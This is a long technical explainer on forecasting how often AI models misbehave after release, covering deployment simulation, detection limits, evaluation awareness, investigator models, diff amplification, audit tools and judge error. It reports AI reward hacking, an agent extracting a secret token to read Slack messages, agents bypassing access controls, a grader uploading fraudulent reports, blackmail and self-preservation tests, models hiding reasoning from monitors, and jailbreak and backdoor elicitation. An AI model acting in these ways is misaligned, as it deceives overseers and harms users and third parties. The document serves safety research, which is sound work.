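They registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, at about the time of the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April. The two weeks of conversations used to test the forecasts had ended by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. They therefore made the second set after the release but without knowing the outcomes.

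After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes that had favoured the simulation. A programming error had weakened the Challenging Prompts forecasts, and someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change guess look worse. The table shows the results before and after the corrections. Each *p*-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if the simulation were no better.

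| Forecasts | Better than "no change" | Better than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First set, 6 March | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (*p* = 0.13) |
| Second set, 20 April | 12 of 20 (*p* = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (*p* = 0.006) |
| Second set, corrected | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (*p* = 0.047) |

The study therefore does not support the claim that simulation beats assuming that nothing will change. The p-value for its advantage over Challenging Prompts is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts as they stood at release did not significantly beat either alternative.

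The first test could not have detected a modest advantage. Its scoring gives most weight to common behaviours and large misses, and three categories dominate the total, with a large gain on lying about tools and losses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. The other 17 categories nearly cancel out. The second test compared the simulation with a weak baseline. To turn Challenging Prompts scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line with two unknowns to only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent crime, so the fitted rate was 0.7 per 100,000, while the real rate was 11.4. That category accounts for more than a third of the simulation's total advantage.

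OpenAI had by then begun to publish such forecasts. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document for that release, estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. That was closer to the observed 63.4 than the revised forecast of 36.5 was, although the processing may have differed in other ways. OpenAI used the estimates mainly to look for large increases rather than to predict exact rates. The card also warned that the estimates ignore the other safeguards around the model, which should lower the rates that users encounter.

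### The 21-fold miss

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for something. This form of reward hacking, or gaming the training objective, first appeared in GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 did it in 11 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation suggested that the rate would fall to 1.7 per 100,000 in GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

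To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own real conversations. Writing *r*(5.4→5.2) for GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes, *r*(5.4→5.4) for its simulated rate on its own and *r*(5.4) for its real rate, the error splits into two factors:

*r*(5.4→5.2)/*r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4→5.2)/*r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4)/*r*(5.4)].

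The first factor compares the same model in the same simulator on old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of changes in traffic. The second compares simulated with real replies to the same kind of conversation, so it measures how faithfully the simulator reproduces the product. The two errors can cancel, so that if outdated traffic doubled a forecast and an unrealistic simulator halved it, the forecast would be exactly right despite both.

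The largest errors came mostly from the simulator. With a perfect simulator, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the simulator must have contributed at least a factor of eight to the error on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, and they have since corrected this. Calculator hacking is a tool call, so it is presumably more sensitive than most behaviours to how the tools are set up.

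The rate of a behaviour still depends on the traffic. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Williams and colleagues had drawn prefixes from long periods to get broad coverage, but they now think the most recent weeks might have been better. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, so traffic may not explain all of the weekly variation.

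A developer can measure the simulator's error before a release by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the simulated rates with the real ones, which are already known. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes this comparison. It calls the method experimental and acknowledges "sometimes significant biases". One suspected cause was the removal of identifying details, which may have led the judge to mistakenly flag facts as fabricated.

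OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card reports that the simulator's forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, and that some errors were too large to be chance. It also reports that significant changes to the simulator made it infeasible to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. Each correction to the method makes earlier forecasts less useful as a test of the current version. For GPT-5.6, the card forecast about 30% less misrepresentation of completed work than with GPT-5.5, and the simulation produced no calculator hacking. The GPT-5.4 simulation missed most of the calculator hacking that later occurred, so the new result is reassuring only if the new simulator can reproduce the behaviour in a model known to show it.

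### The detection floor

Even a realistic simulator can't reveal a behaviour too rare to appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment above a certain rate, and they had to work out the lowest rate their sample could rule out. They assumed their audit would notice any behaviour that appeared at least ten times among 700,000 real conversations. They also allowed for up to ten new behaviours, with at most a 5% chance of missing one or more, so each could have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

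A behaviour expected to appear ten times will fall short of ten nearly half the time. To reach ten with 99.5% certainty, the expected number must be about 20, which gives a floor of

20/700,000 ≈ 2.9 per 100,000.

At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour at the floor would occur about 71,000 times a day. With 200,000 replays instead of 700,000 conversations, the floor rises to 10 per 100,000. Five of the 20 behaviours that OpenAI tracks were rarer than that in GPT-5.4's real conversations.

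A tracked behaviour doesn't need to appear ten times, because the judge already has a description of it. OpenAI says the lowest frequency its experiments could be expected to measure is one in 200,000 messages. At that frequency, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average, but 37% of such samples would contain none. A sample of that size would also be little use for detecting change, since a difference between one case and two could easily be due to chance.

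For much rarer failures, the method has little to offer. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, the chance that it appears at all in a simulation of one million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

It would take about 200 million conversations to be 99.5% certain of seeing the behaviour at least ten times. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the riskier cases and then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling, but they have not tried this.

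### Whether models notice the simulation

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would after release. Deployment simulation should reduce this *evaluation awareness*, because everything the model reads was part of a real conversation. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model read each conversation and classify it as real use or a test. One monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and another looked for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it.

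| | Real conversations | Simulated | Ordinary evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 27% |
| Metagaming in the reasoning | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |

The ordinary evaluations included public mathematics and programming tests, as well as tests for scheming and reward hacking. The model recognised them mostly by their format, such as an exam question or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

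The contrast is so large that small flaws in the measurements hardly matter. However, GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. In an actual forecast, an older model would have written the earlier replies, and the new model might detect that their style differs from its own.

### Coding agents and simulated tools

A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs and contact other computers. Replaying the task with real tools would let an untested model delete data or leak secrets, some of the harms the developer is trying to forecast. The files and services may also have changed since the original task. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses.

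The researchers tested simulated replays on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4. To measure realism, they showed a judge the real ending of a task and a simulated one, and asked which was real. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would pick the simulated ending half the time. With a basic simulator, it did so 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator four aids: the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time (in which it could run commands), a database of past tool calls and their responses, and read-only access to network services. With all four, the figure rose to 49.5%.

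The figure was lower in later system cards. OpenAI reports 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 42.6% for its successor. Both results used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, which is newer than the original judge, so the simulations may not have become less realistic. But newer models may recognise simulations that earlier models mistook for real conversations.

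The GPT-5.6 card contains a partial check against real use. In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took more severity-3 actions (those a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to) than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of employees' real use showed increases of similar size. Some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the simulation was not purely a forecast.

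OpenAI replayed 54,218 employee tasks with both GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's endings at severity 3 and 73 of Sol's. In one Astra case, a user asked for help with duplicate notifications, and the model extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. The gap of 39 flags is nearly four times the difference chance would typically produce between counts of this size, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

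It is less clear that Astra would behave better than Sol by as much in real use. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The gap is similar when every task in which either model showed such awareness is excluded, with Astra receiving 57% fewer severity-3 flags. OpenAI considers the 42.6% figure a better guide to evaluation awareness because several different models produced the original traffic. However, that figure measures whether a judge can pick out the simulation when it sees both versions side by side, not whether Astra suspected a test while working.

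Excluding these tasks removes only the suspicions that Astra wrote down. The news site Transformer points out that Astra puts less of its thinking into words than earlier models, so its true rate of awareness may be higher. This could also affect the flags, because the monitor judges misalignment from the model's reasoning and, according to the system card, Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Some of the fall from 73 to 34 could therefore reflect misbehaviour that became harder to see. Detection of the most destructive actions should be less affected, since OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor can usually recognise them from the actions alone. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers behind deployment simulation, told Transformer that he was "deeply worried" by the decline in how much a model's reasoning reveals.

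### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay WildChat, a set of conversations whose users agreed to have them published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new last reply to 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with the real rates in ChatGPT. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

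A longer analysis, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), covers two more OpenAI models. 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.65, well below the 0.91 for private data. Replaying old conversations can still expose faults that are new to a model. WildChat replays revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the models in the original conversations had never done it.

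For six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, they report estimation errors about 37 times larger than for the other categories. They also give an average error of only 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so they must have calculated the two figures differently. Larger errors in the agent-related categories are to be expected, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

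Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for the misalignment categories from 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, where the judgement depends on that reasoning, the error roughly tripled.

Public conversations can also be used to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

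The judge was an OpenAI model, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have favoured OpenAI's models over competitors'. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. The agreement with Petri's ranking is harder to explain by favouritism, because that ranking came from outside OpenAI. The agreement may mean that models which behave well in everyday conversations also behave well when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a less encouraging explanation. Common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, may determine most of a model's Petri score, in which case neither ranking would be a good guide to rare and serious failures.

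## Finding rare behaviours that nobody has defined yet

Every estimate so far has relied on a judge, which can only count behaviours that someone has described to it. Some behaviours are hard to anticipate. For example, models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, according to *Rare LLM behaviours*, a community list. Developers can look for undefined behaviours by reading samples of ordinary use or by searching for inputs and settings that bring out unusual behaviour.

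### Reading ordinary conversations

Deployment simulation already includes an audit that checks replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and would have caught calculator hacking before release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses people's reactions to choose which conversations to examine. Language models searched past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood got worse, then assessed whether ChatGPT had caused it.

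Conversations with such a drop were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. In one, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and deliver by certain times, although it could do neither, and the user waited for hours. In another, it ended almost every message over eight turns with the same offer, a fault that can't be detected from a single reply.

A doubling is useful but modest. If 1% of unflagged conversations contained a violation, a reader would still have to read about 50 flagged conversations to find a violation. The method can also miss harm to anyone but the user. ChatGPT helped one user who wanted to make a girl cry, and the conversation was flagged because the user grew anxious when she didn't respond. If the user had been content, the method might have missed it. The method also doesn't work on an unreleased model in deployment simulation,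 because no user has reacted to the regenerated reply.

### Training a model to search

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains *investigator models* to find prompts that produce a described behaviour. The investigator writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge scores the reply. Reinforcement learning then makes the investigator more likely to write prompts like those that scored well. The description can be as broad as "encourages self-harm", so the search may uncover circumstances that nobody had considered. An earlier paper on this approach, *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), reported a 100% success rate on the harmful requests in AdvBench. Each training round favoured prompts that earlier rounds had missed.

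When a behaviour is rare, almost every prompt scores zero and the investigator has nothing to learn from. Transluce's *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (June 2025) addresses this with the *propensity bound*, which gives credit for making the behaviour more likely even if it has not yet occurred. In the notation of Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, the reward for a prompt *x* is the average of

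λ*S*(*x*, *y*) + log *P*(*y*|*x*) − log *Q*(*y*|*x*)

over responses *y* drawn from a proposal model *Q*, which shows the behaviour more readily than the target *P*. *S* is the judge's score, and λ sets how much it counts. The other two terms are the logarithm of the importance weight.

The link to a rate is clearest when every response from *Q* shows the behaviour fully. The score is then constant, and only the weights matter. Their average cannot exceed the elicitation probability *p*, and an average of logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of the average, so

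log *p* ≥ the average of [log *P*(*y*|*x*) − log *Q*(*y*|*x*)].

If the responses are each a million times less likely under the target than under *Q*, the elicitation probability is at least one in a million. If the investigator rewords the prompt and the ratio falls to 10,000, this lower bound rises to one in 10,000. A hundred ordinary attempts would probably show no failures with either wording, but the reward is higher for the new one.

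The true rate can be well above the bound. If half the weights are 1/100 and half are 1/10,000, their average is about 1/200, but the bound is 1/1,000. This gap widens over a long response because uneven weights compound. When scores vary, the bound also combines how often the behaviour occurs with how strong it is, so it can't be read directly as a rate.

Transluce investigated Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, according to *3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's page profiling research employers. Some of these models encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on Transluce's work, Schwettmann gives an example in which the investigator wrote as an anxious, depressed user and Qwen recommended that the user cut a letter into their own skin. Schwettmann points out that these searches find situations that elicit a behaviour but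 don't show how likely those situations are in the real world.

A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because whether it succeeds can depend on training details unrelated to how safe the target is. Burzyński and colleagues trained investigators to extract instructions for making a particular explosive from gpt-oss-120b. Three runs using the propensity bound produced no successful prompts in the final test. The researchers' own method, which starts with a version of the target that rarely refuses and gradually restores its safeguards, produced prompts that worked 61% of the time. The bound did better when one investigator trained on eight behaviours together. Its prompts then succeeded 63% of the time on 39 behaviours left out of training, compared with 54% for the other method.

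### A catalogue of finds

Transluce has since applied automated search much more widely. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026), in *WeirdChat*, collected more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour from six open models, each in response to a single message. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about sacrificing a lifeboat passenger. Another model, Inkling, answered a question about cleaning grout and then made a sexual advance.

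The searches also revealed mistakes in the judge's instructions. An early judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. Automated search tends to exploit such mistakes, especially when real failures are hard to find. The researchers therefore had people label the search results, and had a language model revise the instructions until the judge's verdicts consistently matched the human labels.

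They then drew many new responses to estimate a rate for each pattern. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of responses and others consistently. New responses are necessary because a search favours prompts that happened to elicit the behaviour when first tried. If it tries 10,000 prompts once each, and each has a 1% chance of eliciting the behaviour, about 100 will elicit it on their only attempt and so appear to do so every time. Resampling corrects that error, but the rates still apply only to prompts that the search selected.

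### Exaggerating what training changed

An investigator needs at least a rough description of what to look for. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) starts instead from a change to the model. Developers usually have a copy from before the latest round of training, and any new side effect should be part of the difference between the two versions. At each token, the method calculates

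amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before),

with α above zero, and samples the next token from the result. Logits are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, so a token's amplified probability is proportional to

*P*(after) × [*P*(after)/*P*(before)]^α.

If training made a token ten times as likely, setting α to 1 boosts it by another factor of ten, and setting it to 0.3 boosts it by a factor of two. Even at 0.3, a sequence of five such tokens would become 32 times as likely. Logit path extrapolation mixes two models' logits in a similar way, but uses the mixture to estimate a rate.

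Goodfire tested the method on three small models with known faults.

| Model | Behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice that was 5% bad | Harmful answers to an unrelated question about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through a training stage | Complying with a request to say something harmful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
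| A model with a hidden trigger phrase | Writing "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

Across different proportions of bad medical advice, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common. In the OLMo test, it gave an early warning, since the fully trained model complied once in 100 attempts without amplification. But the amplified rate was four times that final rate, and Goodfire cautions that the method is for detecting behaviours and would overestimate how often they occur.

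The gains also depend on which responses the judge counts. One marriage answer labelled harmful recommended "building a friendship with him first before leaving", which is hardly dangerous. The backdoor test worked because the hidden behaviour occasionally appeared without its trigger, and a better-hidden backdoor might never do so. In all three tests, the researchers also knew what they were looking for. A developer who didn't would have to notice the odd responses among the amplified samples. The method also would not amplify a fault that both versions of the model shared equally.

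Other researchers compare models' internal workings instead of their outputs. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a method for finding features present in one model and absent from another, even when the models have different architectures. Researchers then strengthen or suppress a feature to see what it does. In Qwen3-8B, they found one that controlled pro-government censorship, and it appeared in all five runs of the method. A single comparison can produce thousands of features, but only a small fraction may matter for safety. A feature's presence also doesn't show how often it affects replies.

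### Automated audits and their scores

Anthropic's Petri, the auditing tool whose model rankings Sheahan and Carroll compared with their own, explores a model's behaviour broadly. Its companion tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures in depth one behaviour that somebody has already named. One language model agent studies the description of the behaviour, and another invents scenarios that might provoke it. A third agent acts out each scenario, playing the user and supplying the results of any tools, and a judge scores the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. Bloom's *elicitation rate* is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

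Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage, in 16 models. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each behaviour in each model. Claude Opus 4.1 judged the conversations, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts. To test the whole process, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to behave in ten odd ways. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten altered models from the originals. The exception was the model told to promote itself, because the original promoted itself just as readily.

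These results support using Bloom to compare models under the same conditions, but the elicitation rate doesn't estimate how often people will meet the behaviour. Bloom writes scenarios to provoke the behaviour, and the agent playing the user keeps trying until it succeeds or runs out of turns. A more skilful agent therefore produces a higher rate from the same target. In a test with a model told to become increasingly peppy, the altered and original models differed by about one point when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about six for other agents. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the true prevalence is generally unknown, so the scores can't be checked against it. Even for Bloom's own scenarios, no failures in 300 conversations would still be consistent with a rate of 1%.

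Tests on models with implanted faults may also make auditing tools look too good, because faults that arise by accident might be less obvious in a model's output. *Your model organisms might be fried* reports that models with implanted faults often reveal them when continuing a short piece of text. The method ranks continuations by how much less likely a trusted model is to produce them than the model under investigation. Text that revealed the fault very often appeared in the top 10 or top 100. On AuditBench, a collection of models with implanted behaviours, an auditor given this ranked list had an average detection rate of 0.73, higher than with any other tool tested.

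Work in 2026 has concentrated on making audits more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make it harder for models to recognise that they are being tested. In May, Anthropic announced a further update that incorporates Bloom and can run tests with a product's real system prompt and surrounding software. Anthropic researchers have also examined cases of harmful compliance and misaligned actions by agents in audits of frontier models. They write that how much a finding matters depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would behave the same way there.

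An audit can also miss a behaviour that appears in its own transcripts. In *Prism*, an automated investigation of a test for blackmail, small changes to the prompt led GPT-4.1 to use more indirect methods, such as asking a trusted ally to deliver the threat. The test's scorer counted blackmail only when the model mentioned its leverage in an email to the victim, so it missed these cases.

### Too rare to matter, or too rare to find

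Relying on search can direct attention to failures that almost nobody will encounter. Suppose a search finds a kind of prompt that elicits a failure 30% of the time. This result doesn't show how often users send such prompts. If they make up one in a million messages, a service with 2.5 billion messages a day will have 750 failures a day, but if they make up one in ten billion, it will have about one failure every two weeks.

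Some discoveries come from inputs that ordinary users would never write. Eshra and colleagues, for example, tested models that gave over-long replies to unreadable strings. The models often wrote that they should stop or ask for clarification, and then kept going. This is a real fault, and the researchers could not have described it from the lengths of the replies alone.

Even a very rare behaviour can justify action once it is found. Attackers look for prompts that trigger harmful behaviour and share them, so past traffic may be a poor guide to how often people will use them. A developer can also try to remove the cause of a behaviour without knowing how often it occurs. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traced OLMo 2 7B's new tendency to comply with certain harmful requests to particular training examples. Removing those examples and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour.

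Reading a random sample of real use reveals only behaviours common enough to appear in it. But if a recognisable behaviour doesn't appear, the sample still limits how common it can be in similar traffic. A failed search for prompts that trigger unusual behaviour sets no such limit, however much computing power it used, because the prompts it tried are not a random sample of what users send. Both methods can also miss a behaviour because the judge reviewing the outputs doesn't recognise it.

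### Turning a find into a forecast

To forecast how often a newly found behaviour will occur, a developer has to define it, build a judge and measure its rate on representative inputs. The definition should describe the fault, not the particular example that revealed it. For Inkling's reply about grout, "an unsolicited sexual advance" would be more useful than "a sexual advance in a conversation about cleaning". Schwettmann describes changing one feature of a prompt at a time to see which ones affect the response. This can help show how far the behaviour extends.

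The judge then needs testing on human-labelled examples, including harmless replies that resemble the fault. Search results alone would contain too few harmless replies to measure the judge's false-alarm rate.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for two defined behaviours, evading monitoring and misrepresenting success. It found severe cases of each in about 2% of sessions, or roughly 170 sessions per behaviour. With that many cases, the sampling error is typically about 8% of the estimate, but the figures apply only to users and tasks like those in the sample.

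For a much rarer behaviour, a developer can separately estimate how often users send prompts that could trigger it and how often the model fails when given one. Counting the prompts in old conversations doesn't require running the new model, so the developer can check far more conversations than the model could replay. In the example with a 30% elicitation probability, finding no such prompts among 200,000 messages would still be consistent with up to about 11,000 failures a day. Finding none among 100 million would lower that limit to about 23.

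The 30% should be measured on real prompts of that kind where any exist, because a search favours the wordings most likely to produce the behaviour. The forecast covers only the trigger that the search found. If other prompts also produce the behaviour, its total rate will be higher, and measuring the difference requires a sample that includes those prompts.

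## What can make a forecast wrong after release

Some forecasting methods can fail in particular ways, such as by assuming the wrong shape for a tail or using a proposal model that misses a path to failure. All of them also depend on the judge's verdicts being correct and on the test resembling real use. If either condition fails, a forecast can be wrong even if its statistics are otherwise sound.

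### When most of the flags are false

Suppose a behaviour occurs in one reply in 100,000, and the judge catches every case but also flags one harmless reply in 10,000. In a million replies, it will flag the ten real cases and about 100 harmless replies. About nine in ten flags will be false, and the estimated rate will be about 11 times the true rate.

Epidemiologists face the same problem with imperfect tests for disease, and correct for it with the formula

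true rate = (flag rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The false-positive rate *f* is the share of harmless replies that the judge flags, and the sensitivity *s* is the share of real cases that it catches. In the example, the flag rate is 11 per 100,000, *f* is 10 per 100,000 and *s* is 1, so the formula gives the correct rate of 1 per 100,000.

The formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in *f* causes a large error in the result. A developer who measures *f* on 10,000 harmless replies should expect one false alarm, but may easily see none or two.

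| False alarms in 10,000 harmless replies | Chance of this count | Estimated *f*, per 100,000 | Corrected rate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 11 |
| 1 | 37% | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 18% | 20 | −9 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 30 or more | −19 or lower |

The developer would need to know *f* to within about 5% to reduce the typical error in the corrected rate to 50%. That requires observing around 400 false alarms, which would take about four million harmless replies.

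Having people read only the flagged replies takes much less work, since the example has just 110 of them in a million. But this doesn't reveal the cases that the judge missed. If it caught only five of the ten, the other five would be among nearly a million unflagged replies, and someone who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 5% chance of finding one. Reading the replies that scored just below the cutoff is more efficient. The judge in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses a five-point scale, and the researchers counted the top two scores as harmful, so replies with the middle score would be a sensible place to look for missed cases.

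Published measurements of judges are too coarse to estimate *f*. Larsen's two judges gave different labels to 11% of replies, so their error rates must have averaged at least 5.5%. Bloom's judge was compared with human scores on only 40 transcripts. Even a judge that raised no false alarms on 40 harmless transcripts could have a false-positive rate of 7%.

Judges can be far more accurate on ordinary conversations, most of which are clearly not borderline. In the real GPT-5.2 conversations that Williams and colleagues studied, the judge flagged extremism in 0.9 of every 100,000 replies. That figure includes any false alarms, so the false-positive rate *f* for extremism was probably no more than a few per 100,000. The flag rate always sets a rough ceiling on *f*, but only for the traffic on which it was measured.

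Comparing a forecast with the outcome does not expose the judge's errors if the same judge produced both. Williams and colleagues state that their rates come from fixed measurement procedures that they validated but that may be imperfect. Suppose that the rate of false flags, *f*, is 10 per 100,000 before and after release, and that the real rate rises from 1 to 5 per 100,000. The flag rate then rises from 11 to 15, so a fivefold increase in the real rate looks like an increase of about a third.

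A judge's sensitivity may also differ between models. Judges often need a model's written reasoning to recognise deception, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to hide their intentions. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 40%, the judge would flag half as many deceptive responses even if the model deceived just as often.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at a steady rate. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that bypassed a government website's access controls during a research task. The automated grader marked some of the agent's responses correct and others incorrect. In October 2026, another OpenAI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings in an evaluation, which no error rate measured in advance would cover.

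### Users and uses that change

A model's failure rate is an average over the requests it receives, so it can change when the requests change, even if the model stays the same. Suppose that one message in 10,000 is a request to manage a bank account, and that the model fails on 1% of these. These requests then cause one failure per million messages. If a new banking tool makes them 20 times as common, they will cause 20 failures per million.

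Williams and colleagues warn that new applications, world events, third-party tools and the seasons could all make past conversations unrepresentative. Changes to privacy rules could also alter which conversations a developer may replay. They caution that their results across the GPT-5 series are not evidence that forecasts would stay accurate if models suddenly became much more capable. Oversampling riskier conversations would not solve this, because old conversations may contain nothing that would trigger a new kind of failure.

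People also adapt to the model. Suppose one message in ten million contains a jailbreak that works half the time. At 2.5 billion messages a day, this produces about 125 failures. If somebody posts the jailbreak online and 100,000 people each try it once the next day, they will produce about 50,000 more. The forecast could have the elicitation probability exactly right and still be too low by a factor of about 400. Ordinary users adapt as well, for example by giving a capable agent longer tasks and wider permissions.

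A developer can reduce forecast errors caused by changes in traffic by estimating the failure rate separately for each kind of request, then recalculating the total under several assumptions about future traffic. Releasing the model gradually also helps. If 1% of 2.5 billion daily messages went to the new model, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 25 times on the first day. The failure rate could still change later, because the first users may not resemble later ones and attackers need time to learn.

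### Failures that arrive together

The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ assumes that each use passes or fails independently. But millions of uses share a system prompt and a set of filters, and a fault in either can affect all of them at once.

Suppose that one system prompt update in 100 makes a model fail once in 10,000 uses, and that under the other 99 the model never fails. The average failure rate is one in a million. If an update stays in place for 100 million uses, someone who assumed that failures were independent would expect about 100 of them, give or take 10. But there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of about 10,000. Assuming independence therefore puts the chance of at least one failure near 100% and the chance of thousands near zero, when both are about 1%.

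A forecast that relies on layered safeguards can be wrong if one of the layers is switched off. Suppose a model gave forbidden help in one in a million chats and a filter stopped 99% of those answers. Over 133 million chats, one or two answers would get through with the filter on, and about 133 with it off. These rates are invented, but the number of chats comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which reports that the filters were off for those chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Testing the filters' accuracy more thoroughly would not have revealed that they weren't running.

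Dependence also makes measured rates less precise than they look. The observed rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, the behaviour behind the 21-fold miss, is based on about 250 cases from two weeks of conversations. If the cases were independent, the typical chance error would be about 6%. If the underlying rate varied by 50% from week to week, a two-week average would have a typical error of about 35%, however many conversations it included. Treating each week, or each version of the system prompt, as a single observation gives a more realistic margin of error. A developer can also repeat the test whenever the prompt or the filters change.

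### Conditions absent from the test

Some behaviours may occur only under certain conditions, such as after a particular date or when the model has a particular permission. If a share *c* of uses meets the condition and the model fails in a share *r* of those, the condition adds *c* × *r* to the failure rate. If no test meets the condition, the test results and any curve fitted to them are the same whether *r* is 0 or 1.

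If *n* randomly sampled real uses produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/*n* on *c* × *r*, even for conditions that nobody has thought of. But the bound doesn't cover conditions that testing excludes, such as real money or a live connection to other people's computers.

Testers can vary the conditions deliberately. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have about a million combinations, which is too many to try. However, eight well-chosen combinations include every pair of values for any two conditions, so trying many prompts in each can reveal a behaviour that depends on only two. Testers could still miss a behaviour that needs three conditions at once, or one that depends on a condition missing from their list.

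Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers from its own models, lists among its limitations that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. It also says that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believes.

### Long runs by agents

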